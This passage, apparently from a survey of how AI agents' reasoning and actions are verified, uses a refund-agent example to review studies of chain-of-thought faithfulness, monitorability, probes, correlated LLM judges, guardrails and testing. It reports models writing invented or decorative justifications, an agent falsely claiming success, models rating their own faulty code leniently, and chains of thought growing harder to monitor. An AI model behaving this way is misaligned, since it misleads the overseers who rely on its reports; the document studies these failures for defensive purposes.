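| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 28.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |

Shuffling the sentences of the written reasoning changed o4-mini's mathematics answers 84% of the time and GPT-5.4's 2.5% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most of the models write "decorative" reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes a model's answers depend on the steps it writes.

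A simpler possible explanation for the low figures is that the model could work out the answer again after a deletion. The film-review prompts contained the original review along with the remaining sentences, and the other tasks used the same structure. Kimi-K2.5 shows how misleading low necessity can be. It solved only 2% of the mathematics problems when told to answer directly and 96% when it could reason first, yet deleting a sentence almost never mattered.

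The high figures are also doubtful. Random guessing between the two possible answers would recover the original about half the time, even without seeing the review. With the review visible, o4-mini recovered only 1.6% of answers from single sentences. Many of its follow-up runs may have contained no readable answer, which the scoring would count as a change. A similar problem had already occurred on another task in the study, where correcting a faulty answer parser lowered Claude Opus's necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

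A written reasoning step can accurately report how an agent made a decision even if the agent would reach the same decision without it. Suppose the refund agent writes that order 4417 arrived 12 days ago, that the limit is 30 days, and that 12 is within 30. If a tester deletes the last statement, the agent can repeat the comparison from the first two and reach the same decision, even though the deleted statement may have described exactly how it decided the first time.

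Basu and Chakraborty's argument against such redundancy misreads an inequality. They reason that if a model has *k* independent routes to the answer, deleting one step can disrupt at most one of them, so necessity is at most 1/k. They infer that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on film reviews would require at least 1,000 routes, which is implausible, but the inequality implies at most 1,000. Two routes are enough to bring necessity to zero, because deleting a step from one leaves the other intact.

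### Altering a step

Testers can alter a sentence instead of deleting it, which gives the model something wrong to follow rather than a gap it can fill. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step, cut off everything after it and had the model continue. In the kettle example, a tester would change "12 days ago" to "41 days ago" in the agent's text and leave the true date in the order record.

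When a step in its written reasoning is altered, a model can ignore the change, correct it openly or carry the error into its answer. Gemma-2-9B carried the error into 3.9% of its answers on school mathematics, 22.3% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The kinds of alteration differed between the mathematics and the other tasks, so Jia and Mu also tested altered numbers on difficult arithmetic. These led to errors in 64.5% of cases, about 16 times the rate on school mathematics. How hard the model found the task mattered far more than the kind of alteration.

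The test is less informative when the answer stays correct, because the model may have either ignored the altered step or read and corrected it. The share of these cases judged as ignored ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the judge's instructions. Only the share of errors carried into the answer was stable across those instructions.

Jia and Mu call a text "load-bearing" if it constrains what follows, and distinguish this from faithfulness. If the refund agent refuses after reading the false "41 days ago", that shows the written number can affect its decision. It doesn't establish why the agent wrote "12 days ago" in the original run, or whether comparing that number with 30 days determined its decision then.

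They also see two difficulties for monitoring, which are that the written reasoning has little effect on easy tasks and that an error on hard tasks spreads before a monitor can intervene. The second is less serious if the agent's harness can hold a tool call, because a monitor can then read all of the reasoning before the refund goes out.

### Correct solutions from unrelated traces

People can disagree about whether a reasoning step written in ordinary prose is correct. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 mazes. Before giving a path, each model wrote a trace in the format of A*, a search algorithm that explores the most promising cells first. A program replayed the trace and rejected it if, for example, it entered a wall or closed a cell that the search had not opened.

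Some models trained on correct traces. Others trained on traces swapped between mazes, so that each problem came with a correct path but a search record from a different maze. The table shows how often each kind of model found a path.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Correct traces: solved | Valid traces among those solutions | Swapped traces: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same type | 79.9% | 97.7% | 83.3% |
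| Without loops | Long corridors | 54.0% | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Cave-like | Same type | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% |
| Cave-like | Another cave-like type | 62.1% | 85.2% | 95.4% |

None of the swapped models' solutions had a valid trace. Even models trained on correct traces sometimes produced a correct path with an invalid trace. In a separate experiment with mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, only 51.8% of correct solutions had a valid trace.

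Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions did not reliably make traces valid more often. For the model trained on correct traces of cave-like mazes, it raised the share of mazes solved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model trained on mazes without loops, trace validity rose slightly.

Writing the traces still helped, even though their apparent meaning had nothing to do with the maze. The swapped model solved 83.3% of the loop-free mazes, compared with 10.0% for a model trained on such mazes without any traces. A shop therefore can't infer from better refund decisions that the agent's reasoning describes how it makes them.

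These models had about 380 million parameters and were trained only on mazes, so the size of the effect may differ for agents trained on human language. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results after further training an 8-billion-parameter language model, but acknowledge that the model's unknown earlier training complicates the comparison.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's parameters can compare its text with its activations, the numbers its layers compute for each token. Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku by mapping which internal features affected its output. In some cases, the model had invented a plausible argument for an answer it already had from the prompt. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) points out that the invention was visible in the map but not in the text.

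Using a probe, a small classifier that predicts something about the model from its activations, takes less compute. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues in which models often kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. If a probe showed that the refund agent had settled on paying before it looked up the date, the sentence about 12 days would be suspect as the reason for the payment, though it could still accurately describe a check the agent made afterwards.

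Jia and Mu trained probes to predict whether Gemma would ignore, correct or follow an altered step. Accuracy appeared to be 99.9% but fell to 75.0% when they replaced faulty labels, so a probe's score depends on the labels it learns from. Adding the direction that the probe had found to the model's activations failed to change its behaviour in all 11,556 attempts. At the strongest setting, a combination of eight directions changed the behaviour in about a quarter of the cases in which the model followed the error. The probes could predict what the model would do without identifying what caused it.

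Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that these descriptions are scored by how well the original activations can be reconstructed from them. A description can therefore identify an internal state accurately without explaining its role in the decision, so any explanation it gives needs a separate test.

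None of this work checks a whole agent run. Jia and Mu describe circuit tracing as labour-intensive and limited to individual examples. They used probes to examine activations around one altered step in answers to benchmark questions. An agent handling a refund makes several model calls, with tool results between them, and some of the agent transcripts that METR examined after the Hugging Face attack ran to millions of tokens. A shop that rents its model from a provider usually can't inspect the model's activations.

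### Monitorability

Monitorability is how well a reader can predict or detect a given property of a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness because the chain of thought can omit part of the model's reasoning, as long as it contains a reliable sign of that property. Monitorability can also differ from one property to another. For example, the refund agent's chain of thought might show that it had picked the wrong order but not that it had ignored the time limit.

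METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) defends this weaker standard. METR regards the chain of thought as a scratchpad, which should be most informative when a model needs it to do the task. In theory, a model can need it because one pass through the model's layers allows only a fixed amount of sequential computation. Nwadike and colleagues explain that writing intermediate results lets the model continue a computation that would not fit in one pass.

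The professor hint needs no working out, so a model can use it without writing about it. METR therefore created harder clues, such as an answer hidden in a sum or a riddle, and paired them with mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. It used a relaxed definition of faithfulness, which written reasoning met if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step of working it out. If the clue was "7 + 8 × 2", a model might write that a dream had told it to multiply 8 by 2, then add 7. The dream is made up, but a reader can still follow the calculation to 23.

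In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly did neither. METR also gave OpenAI's o3 each problem, chain of thought and answer, but not the clue, and had it judge whether the model had used one. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. Even when the clues were simple enough to use without written reasoning, it detected their use about 99% of the time on average.

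The 3.8% false-alarm rate would matter where the behaviour is rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs used a clue, the detector would flag about 99 of them and 376 others, so only about a fifth of its warnings would be right. The test may also have been easier than real monitoring, because the runs with clues involved problems the model could not solve and the runs without clues involved problems it could, which may have helped the detector tell them apart. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and all of these models date from 2025.

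*Beyond Semantics* gives another reason for caution. Its models trained on swapped traces benefited from writing traces that made no sense for the maze, so a model can depend on the text it writes even if people can't understand it. METR acknowledges that it can't guarantee the text will be readable, and bases its case on what it found in models trained on human language.

The reassurance is limited in the kettle case because an agent can compare 12 with 30 without writing anything down. Its written reasoning may therefore include a comparison it didn't use, or leave out one it did. A refund for eight items with different delivery dates and discounts would probably need written calculations, which would give a monitor more to read.

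*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores two components of monitorability. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. The Google DeepMind study used a language model to assign the scores and found that the reasoning of several frontier models scored well on difficult benchmarks. The sentence about 12 days and the 30-day limit would also score well, even if it came from an agent that pays at 41 days. The paper presents the scores as a measure of default behaviour that complements tests with deliberately evasive models.

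Newer models have weakened the case for relying on these 2025 results. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI stated in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than that of its previous models. The paper also reports that Google DeepMind has described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than past models, though still legible and informative.

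Davies and Bearman set a higher standard than METR because their five conditions for monitoring a model's chain of thought include faithfulness, meaning that it must reflect the model's actual computation. The model must also need the chain of thought for complex reasoning, and people must be able to read it. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour expressed in it, and reading it must reveal something that the actions do not. Davies and Bearman found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publishes an indicator for every condition. Much of the published evidence also comes from private evaluations that outsiders cannot easily repeat.

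The shop can test the last condition. It runs the agent on test refunds with delivery dates on both sides of the limit and records which agents or prompts produce payments at 41 days. One judge then reads only the actions from the 12-day runs, and another also reads the chain of thought. If the second judge predicts the 41-day payments no better than the first, reading the agent's reasoning adds nothing to this check.

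## Why reasoning is harder to verify than actions

A short program can establish that a supervisor approved the $64 refund for order 4417 before the agent paid it. Checking why the agent paid it took translators, judges, repeated runs with altered records, and access to the model's activations. Reasoning is harder to check because it differs from actions in several ways, though some of these differences shrink or disappear in particular fields.

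### Outside records

When the agent issues a refund, the payment service keeps its own record of the credit, so the shop doesn't have to rely on what the agent reports. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a benchmark task in which an agent had to turn on an Ubuntu computer's "Do Not Disturb" mode. It clicked the switch and claimed success. A second agent found no decisive evidence in the screenshots, so it ran commands on the computer and confirmed that the task had failed.

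The harness can record an agent's actions, but nothing outside the model records its reasons. A stored chain of thought proves only that the model wrote those words. The text can differ from the computation that produced the answer, as it did in maze-solving models that found correct paths after writing traces for other mazes.

The facts that an agent cites are easier to check than its reasons for acting. If it writes that order 4417 arrived 12 days ago, the shop can look up the date. But the shop has no outside record of whether that date led to the refund.

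Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, draws a related distinction between behavioural and cognitive properties. An observer can define a behavioural property from a system's inputs and outputs. A cognitive property also depends on what the system knows and how it decides. If a self-driving car runs a red light, it may lack the rule, or it may have the rule and give priority to something else. Sifakis defines a dishonest agent *x* as one that satisfies

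says(x, p) ∧ knows(x, ¬p)

where p is a statement, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Suppose the refund agent tells the customer that they have no other kettle orders. The log establishes the first half of the formula. It also shows that `get_orders` returned both orders, which is evidence for the second half but doesn't show that the model took the result into account.

Sifakis considers cognitive properties extremely difficult, if not impossible, to validate in current AI systems. He suggests building agents with an explicit store of goals, rules and knowledge that a checker could inspect. That would help only if the agent's decisions depended on the store.

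### Rules and arguments

To apply the approval rule, a program needs the list of approvals, an order number and an amount. Xavier and colleagues restrict Agentproof to rules about the workflow and explicitly exclude properties such as whether what a model writes is true.

Everyday arguments leave out most of their premises. "The kettle arrived 12 days ago, so I can refund it" assumes that the refund limit is 30 days, that the shop counts from delivery, and that nobody has refunded the kettle already. A checker has to decide which of these the agent may leave unstated. If it requires all of them, it will reject most arguments that people would accept, but filling them in may lead it to approve an argument the agent never made.

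Valid arguments for the same refund can also look very different. The agent could count the 12 days since delivery, or work out that the deadline is 23 October and compare it with today's date. Nwadike and colleagues observe that most reasoning problems allow many solution paths. A checker that compared the agent's text with a single reference argument would wrongly reject other valid ones.

Rules for actions can be incomplete too. The shop's policy doesn't specify whether the $50 limit applies to each refund or to the total. But the shop can settle this once and apply the answer to every later refund, whereas the next argument may depend on an assumption that nobody has considered.

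Reasoning is easier to verify when it follows a fixed format, as with the poker agent's labelled lines. Nwadike and colleagues also count programs and tool-call logs as written reasoning, and a computer can run the programs and replay the logs. But the agent then has to express its reasoning in a form that may not suit the decision.

### Judgement under uncertainty

Suppose the customer sends a photo of the cracked kettle. The agent has to judge whether the kettle broke before delivery or the customer dropped it. The agent can't prove either, so its argument for paying can be reasonable without being deductively valid.

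*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyses this kind of decision for agents that rely on stored information. Let p be the probability that a premise is false, w the loss from acting on it when it is false, and h the loss from not acting. The agent should act if

p · w < h

Suppose a wrong refund costs $64 and passing the case to a person costs $10. If the agent estimates a 10% chance that the customer dropped the kettle, paying the refund has an expected loss of $6.40, so the agent should pay. At 20%, the expected loss is $12.80, so it should pass the case on.

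The same calculation shows when further checking is worthwhile. Suppose an inspection of the photo gives the right answer 90% of the time, and p is 10%:

- In 82% of cases, the inspection supports the customer. The chance that the customer dropped the kettle falls to about 1.2%, so the agent pays.
- In the other 18%, the chance rises to 50%, so the agent passes the case on.

The inspection reduces the expected loss from $6.40 to $2.44, so it is worth up to $3.96. For a $15 item, it would be worth nothing, because the agent would pay even after an unfavourable result, when paying would have an expected loss of $7.50.

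To verify this reasoning, a checker would have to test the 10% estimate, and one refund isn't enough to do that. Even if the customer did drop the kettle, 10% may have been a sensible estimate. The shop would need many similar claims to see whether about a tenth of them were false, and in most cases it would never learn whether the claim was true.

A checker can more easily test whether the agent had enough evidence to be confident. In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) had a model diagnose fictional patients, then applied a fixed rule that looked for missing information such as laboratory results. The rule flagged all three overconfident diagnoses, including one that a human reviewer had marked correct, and raised no false alarms. There were few cases and Yin had calibrated the rule, so the results don't show how well it would work on new patients.

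### Judges that make the same mistakes

When no program can check an argument, a person or an LLM judge has to check it. A judge that shares the agent's misconception will accept a faulty argument based on it.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges compared other models' answers with their own, so they marked a wrong answer correct whenever they had made the same mistake. Each judge therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider or family.

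A stronger judge can help, but few models are much stronger than the most capable agents. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested whether judges preferred replies that a model had improved using feedback from the user. For replies by the small model Qwen3-8B, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the improved version in 80.8% of cases and Qwen3-8B itself did so in 67.6%. For replies by Gemini 3 Flash, which is much closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro in ability, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the improved version in 54.6% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash itself did so in 54.4%.

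Adding more judges also helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The number of independent judges that would provide as much information is approximately

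n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.56, the three judges count as 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4. Ten judges built from five smaller open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21 and counted as about 3.5.

This number measures how much separate evidence the votes contain, not how accurate the majority is. The majority vote of the three large models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of 11 judges equivalent to 3.8 independent ones. The study measured errors that judges share with one another, not errors they share with an agent.

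Changing the type of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLMs and decision models, a different class of judge, tended to make mistakes on the same items. The paper lists several possible causes that its data can't separate, including shared training and unstated conventions. If unstated conventions are responsible, some of these shared errors have the same source as the difficulty with unstated premises.

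A judge that assesses actions can make the same mistakes. But the shop can use a program instead of a judge to check the approval rule, and it has no program that can assess the argument about the photo.

### Verification Autonomy Levels

Yin proposes a scale, Verification Autonomy Levels, that classifies a check by the source of its criterion and by what a pass guarantees. Three questions determine the level:

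1. Who or what supplied the criterion?
2. Does a pass mean only that the listed items are correct, or also that none is missing?
3. If it means that none is missing, over what range of cases does this hold?

The table applies the levels to the shop where possible.

| Level | Source of the criterion | What a pass guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | A language model's own declaration | Nothing | The agent writes that it has checked the time limit |
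| L1 | A fixed rule taken from the text or code of the problem | The item matches the rule | A program finds a delivery date and a time limit in the argument |
| L2 | A known correct answer, a measurement or an observed result, independent of the model | The listed items are correct | The payment service's records show the $64 credit |
| L3 | A property written so that a program can always decide it | No item is missing, for one property within a declared range | A program applies the 30-day limit to every order and compares the result with the agent's list |
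| L4 | A proof system for a whole field | No item is missing, for a whole class of properties | The part of the Rust compiler that checks how programs use memory |
| L5 | A universal verifier | No item is missing, for any property | Impossible |

An L2 criterion must be independent of the model, which is a stricter requirement than being external to it. Afoud and Wu accept a separate model call with restricted input as an external check, though they prefer to use a different model. Yin would rate both kinds of check at L0 if the verdict rested only on a language model's answer, because that model's errors are likely to resemble those of the model under test. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between the errors of large and small models and 0.42 between those of large models from different providers, which suggests that independence is a matter of degree.

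Yin also separates criteria for authorisation, truth and effect. The supervisor's approval shows that someone authorised the refund, but the shop needs separate evidence that the kettle was damaged and that the customer received $64.

The second question matters because people often mistake a check of the listed items for a check that the list is complete. If C is the list and P is the required property, the two claims are:

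- Correctness: every item c in C has property P.
- Completeness: every x that has property P is in C.

In one of Yin's mathematics tests, the system had to find every value of *a* that satisfied a condition. It answered 2, but the correct values were 0 and 2. Substituting 2 into the condition confirmed that 2 was a solution but could not show that 0 was missing. Solving the equation and comparing the solutions with the system's answer revealed the omission.

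The refund agent could make a similar mistake by listing only the 30-day limit and payment to the original card as conditions for a refund. A checker could confirm that the refund meets both conditions but miss that it also needs a supervisor's approval. If the shop has encoded its whole policy, a program can compare the agent's list with it. But there is no complete list of everything that might matter in a customer's case. Yin therefore places fact-checking, diagnosis and legal analysis no higher than L2, except for parts that someone has reduced to formal rules.

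Logs of actions can be incomplete too, but for payments the shop can at least compare its log with the payment service's full list.

The scale is a single author's conceptual proposal, and a level doesn't measure how often a check is right. Yin applied it to NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia software that uses language models to screen an application's inputs and outputs, and rated both screens L0. The input screen blocked every attack in two sets of 30 runs, while the output screen blocked none in its two sets.

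Verification did not improve accuracy in Yin's mathematics experiment either. The model alone solved all 20 problems in each of three runs, while the system with a verifier solved 16, 15 and 13. The verifier had passed all 42 of its tests, but the language model sometimes gave it the wrong subproblem to check.

The ratings need independent testing. When language models classified checks without seeing Yin's ratings, their agreement with Yin was 0.43 to 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People other than Yin have not yet tried the procedure on a common set of checks.

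### Formal mathematics

In formal mathematics, reasoning is easier to verify than most actions. A proof checker determines whether a proposed proof of a precise statement is correct, without needing a judge, customer records or interpretation of a message.

The proof is also the product the user wants. A mathematician doesn't need to know how the model found it, because a proof can be valid whether or not it reflects the model's computation. But the shop reads the refund agent's argument partly to learn how the agent will decide the next case, so it matters whether the argument reflects the agent's computation.

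A proof checker can verify a reasoning step only if the step has been stated correctly, because it can also accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. Yin therefore rates Safe, which checks mathematical steps in Lean, L4 for its proof checker and L0 for the statements that a language model writes.

### Actions that depend on intention

Some actions are also hard to verify. *As Expected?* (2026), which tests whether each action had its expected effect, classifies failed actions as easy cases because they leave the environment unchanged. Successful actions are harder because the verifier must check whether the change is the one the agent expected. Similarly, the shop can easily detect an `issue_refund` call that returned an error, but a successful refund for the wrong kettle is harder to detect.

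What the user wants may depend on facts that nobody thought to collect. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes BlackSwan, a system that tries to refute proposed actions. It fixes its hypotheses, then looks for the observations they predict, either in what the agent has already seen or by taking actions that change nothing. Before a refund for order 4391, such a system might test the hypothesis that the customer means another kettle by looking for a newer order. On one group of tasks, BlackSwan without extended thinking beat every comparison method with extended thinking by 11.7 percentage points. An action that survives has passed some serious tests but could still be wrong.

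The user's intention is part of the specification, so uncertainty about it affects checks on both actions and reasoning. The agent's own intention, however, can be hard to verify even when the action is well documented. An agent that refunds the wrong order by mistake leaves the same payment record as one that does so deliberately. METR could only infer a motive for the Hugging Face attack, even with the agents' messages and transcripts.

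### Limiting actions instead

Because reasoning is so hard to verify, the shop could ignore it and instead control what the agent can do. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes such a design. The model proposes an action from a fixed list, a program allows or denies it, and trusted software executes it if allowed. If every action must pass through the program and the program works correctly, nothing the model writes can cause a forbidden action. The paper calls this an authorisation guarantee and distinguishes it from a guarantee about the model's behaviour.

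*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves a similar result by induction, showing that every state in a run is safe. The system starts in a safe state. For each proposed action, either the guardrail blocks it and the state stays the same, or a logic solver shows that the next state is also safe. The proof assumes that the system has translated intentions into formal terms correctly.

These guarantees are valuable, but the agent's decision rule still matters. Suppose one refund agent compares the delivery date with the 30-day limit, and another pays every customer who reports damage. If the customer reports damage to order 4417 within 12 days of delivery, both agents refund the $64, and their actions pass every check. At 41 days, the first agent refuses and the second still requests the refund.

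If the guardrail includes the 30-day limit, it blocks that refund, and the shop may not care why the agent requested it. If nobody encoded the limit, the refund goes through. The shop could not have foreseen this from a long record of refunds for recent orders, because both agents would have produced the same record. A guardrail also can't choose between two permitted refunds or make an agent pay a customer it wrongly refused.

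### Testing both sides of a limit

The shop can tell these two agents apart without reading their reasoning by running each at 12 days and at 41 days, as in the faithfulness test. Here the policy determines the expected decisions, rather than the agent's written argument. Adding cases at 30 and 31 days would also catch an agent that applies a slightly different limit.

Metamorphic testing can be useful even when nobody knows the right answer. The tester changes an input and checks whether the output stays the same or changes as it should. For example, the shop may not know how the kettle broke, but rewording the customer's message shouldn't alter the decision. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports about 560,000 such tests on three language models, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, with mixed results. A failed test reveals an inconsistency but doesn't locate its cause in the model.

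*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu et al., 2026) generates tests for customer service agents automatically. Its program talks to an agent and extracts the conditions the agent mentions, such as a rule that all flights in a booking must have the same cabin class. It then writes requests that meet or break those conditions. The researchers created faulty agents by altering one policy rule at a time. The tests detected all eight faults in an airline agent but only four of eight in a retail agent. One missed fault concerned the accepted reasons for cancelling an order.

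In each of the four domains studied, the tests covered both sides of fewer than a quarter of the limits they reached. Lin and colleagues point out that testing only one side of a limit can't show whether an agent distinguishes between the two sides. The method also takes its expected behaviour from the agent's replies and assumes that the agent usually follows its policy. If the refund agent consistently told customers that the limit was 60 days, this might pass the tests. The shop can avoid the problem by basing the expected decisions on its own policy.

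No finite set of tests can cover every situation. In one of Lin and colleagues' experiments, 126 conditions and 91 ways of changing a test gave 11,466 combinations, of which a run could try 400. The same problem arises with a much simpler agent, whose decision can depend only on ten yes-or-no features of a request, such as whether the customer is new. Those features give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, kinds of request. If the shop tests 100 of them, 2⁹²⁴ different decision rules would fit the results, and although most of these rules are absurd, the tests alone don't exclude them.

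Random sampling provides a weaker guarantee. If the agent decides correctly on all 300 requests drawn at random from the shop's real ones, the shop can be 95% confident that the error rate on such requests is below about 1%. The guarantee no longer holds if the requests change, and an error that occurs once in 10,000 requests would probably not appear in the sample.

The shop has to test easy cases as well as hard ones. Sifakis warns that testing only the hardest cases doesn't work for AI systems, citing simulations in which self-driving software handled difficult traffic situations but failed in easier versions of them. An agent that correctly refuses a refund at 31 days could therefore still pay one at 41.

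## Combining the checks

Each of the four checks misses faults that another would catch, so the shop needs several of them in one system. It has to decide what order they run in, what happens after a rejection, and what happens if the agent keeps failing.

### Order and authority

Each time the model requests `issue_refund`, the harness could go through these steps:

1. The schema validator tests the form of the call.
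2. A program tests the call against the shop's rules: the order belongs to this customer, the amount is right, the 30-day limit has not passed, and a supervisor has approved this order and amount.
3. A program reads the labelled lines in which the agent states the order number, the days since delivery, the time limit and its decision. It compares them with the shop's records and tests whether the decision follows.
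4. A judge reads the customer's message and the list of orders, and decides whether the call names the order that the customer means.
5. If the call passes, the harness executes it. It then compares the payment service's records with the expected credit, and the agent's message with the log.

Ordinary code handles steps 1 to 3 with almost no compute. The judge then evaluates only the calls that pass, and only on the question that no rule can decide. Afoud and Wu use the same order in VReAct, where they call the code checks "gates". They also pair each check with one level of the task, such as the original request or a single step, so that a rejection shows which part to redo. If an amount is malformed, for example, the agent rewrites the call instead of restarting the case.

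The harness must enforce every rejection, limit the number of retries, and have a rule for what happens when they run out. When they do, JevAct, the gate described in *Think Before You Act*, executes the next proposal unchecked. VReAct's design instead ends the run without an answer and reports which level failed. For a payment, it is safer for the harness to refuse the call and send the case to a person, along with the reasons for each rejection.

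### Which rules code can settle

The shop's owner can sort a handful of rules by hand, but a bank whose agent must follow thousands of outside regulations might use a language model to sort them. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether models can do this. Four models labelled 832 conditions as either decidable by a fixed procedure, such as a 24-month retention period for logs, or dependent on judgement, such as the adequacy of a disclosure.

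The models' agreement scores ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 on clear cases, where 1 is perfect agreement, but fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on conditions from the EU AI Act and from FINRA, which regulates US brokers. Some models assigned too many conditions to code and others too few.

On the rules of a working agent, all four models tended to choose code, assigning it 29% to 71% of the conditions that needed judgement, depending on the model. Wrongly assigning a condition to code is the more dangerous error, because the condition then never reaches a judge. Rhodes attributes the error to the rules' wording, which looks mechanical because it names fields such as `customer_consent_logged`. The shop could make the same mistake with a field called `item_damaged`, which code can read even though someone still has to decide whether the kettle is damaged.

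Requiring all four models to agree helped less on the agent's rules. When the models unanimously called a condition decidable, they were right 97% of the time on the regulations but only 83% of the time on the agent's rules. Rhodes therefore adds a test of the code written for each condition. The code must read fields that the agent cannot write, and its result must change when a tester changes those fields but stay the same when the record is reworded. This test removes most of the wrongly admitted conditions but also leaves fewer rules for code to enforce. The evidence is limited because a language model supplied the reference labels for the real rules and only 24 of the agent's conditions needed judgement.

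### Four faults in one refund

The table shows what happens to four separate faults at each of the five steps. For the wrong order, order 4391 is assumed to have arrived 20 days ago. With the real date, 41 days ago, the 30-day rule would block the call in step 2.

| Fault | Where it stops | What reaches the end |
|---|---|---|
| The call gives the amount as `"$64"` | Step 1: the amount must be a number | The correct refund, after the agent rewrites the call |
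| The agent requests the refund without approval | Step 2: the order and amount are not on the approval list | The correct refund if the supervisor then agrees, otherwise a refusal |
| The agent has approval for $58 on order 4391 and requests that refund | Step 4, if the judge notices | The correct refund, or $58 for the wrong kettle if the judge misses it |
| The agent requests the right refund because "damaged goods are refundable" | Step 3: the line for days since delivery is empty | The correct refund, with a completed argument |

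A refund for the wrong order is the fault most likely to get through. The agent's call has the correct form and satisfies every rule, and the labelled lines about order 4391 are true. A judge no better than the helper model in *Gecko* would let about a third of these refunds through. The outcome check would not help if it took the expected credit from the agent's call, because $58 did reach the card as requested. Asking the customer to confirm the order would be more reliable than using the judge alone.

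In the last row, the customer gets the same $64 with or without the check. The completed lines do not show that the agent now uses the time limit, because it may just have filled in the form. Only test runs on both sides of the limit could show that. In Sun and colleagues' system, a failed step weakens the claims that depend on it, but the final result has its own list of conditions and can still pass. The shop could likewise send a refund with a bad argument to a person instead of refusing a customer who is owed the money.

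### Faults that pass two checks

A fault gets past two checks only if both miss it:

share of faults that pass both = m₁ × m₂|₁

Here m₁ is the first check's miss rate (its false acceptance rate), and m₂|₁ is the second check's miss rate on the faults the first one missed.

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of all faults. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of faults get through both. If the second check misses 60% of the faults that the first one missed, 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% get through, three times as many. The second check's overall miss rate can still be 20%, provided it misses only 10% of the faults that the first one caught. Testing each check separately would therefore not reveal the overlap. Measuring it requires running the second check on faults that the first one missed.

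In this example, the correlation between the two checks' misses is 0.5, which is realistic because it is close to what Hossain and colleagues measured for three leading judges. Choosing judges from different companies did not help, because errors correlated about as strongly between providers as within Google's Gemini family. The mixed group of 11 large and small judges had lost to the three leading judges on general preference questions, but on a safety dataset its majority vote was the most accurate of the groups tested, at 71.3%.

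In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The nine judges provided as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%. Kohli chose many questions on which people disagree, so the errors may overlap less on clearer ones.

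Checks of different kinds can also miss the same errors if they use the same specification. JevAct's code and its judge both work from the company's policy, so both can miss a call that goes against the user's request. A third check based on that policy would probably miss it too.

### Self-checking and outside checking

The cheapest judge to set up is the agent itself, asked at the end of its run whether the refund is right. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested this arrangement with ten models. In one experiment, a model wrote a code change and rated its correctness from 0 to 10. The quality of the ratings depended on where the model made them:

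| Where the model rated its own code | Chance that a working change outranked a failing one |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation, with the code in the user's message | 99% |
| In the turn after writing the code | 92% |
| In the same response as the code | 89% |

The model became more lenient mainly towards faulty code. In another experiment, on code that followed malicious instructions planted in a project, one setting made models five times more likely to approve the change. The bias arose when the code appeared as the model's own earlier output in the conversation. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference by itself. The bias was weaker when models rated work by other authors, so a developer who tests a self-check on a fixed set of examples may overestimate how well the check works.

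The shop should therefore give its judge the customer's message, the order records and the proposed call in a new conversation. The judge may not need to be a different model. In one JevAct experiment, GPT-4.1 solved 53.3% of airline tasks without the gate, 67.3% when another copy of GPT-4.1 answered the gate's questions, and 68.0% to 72.0% when one of three other language models answered them. These judges answered narrow questions about a proposed call, which is easier than assessing a whole run.

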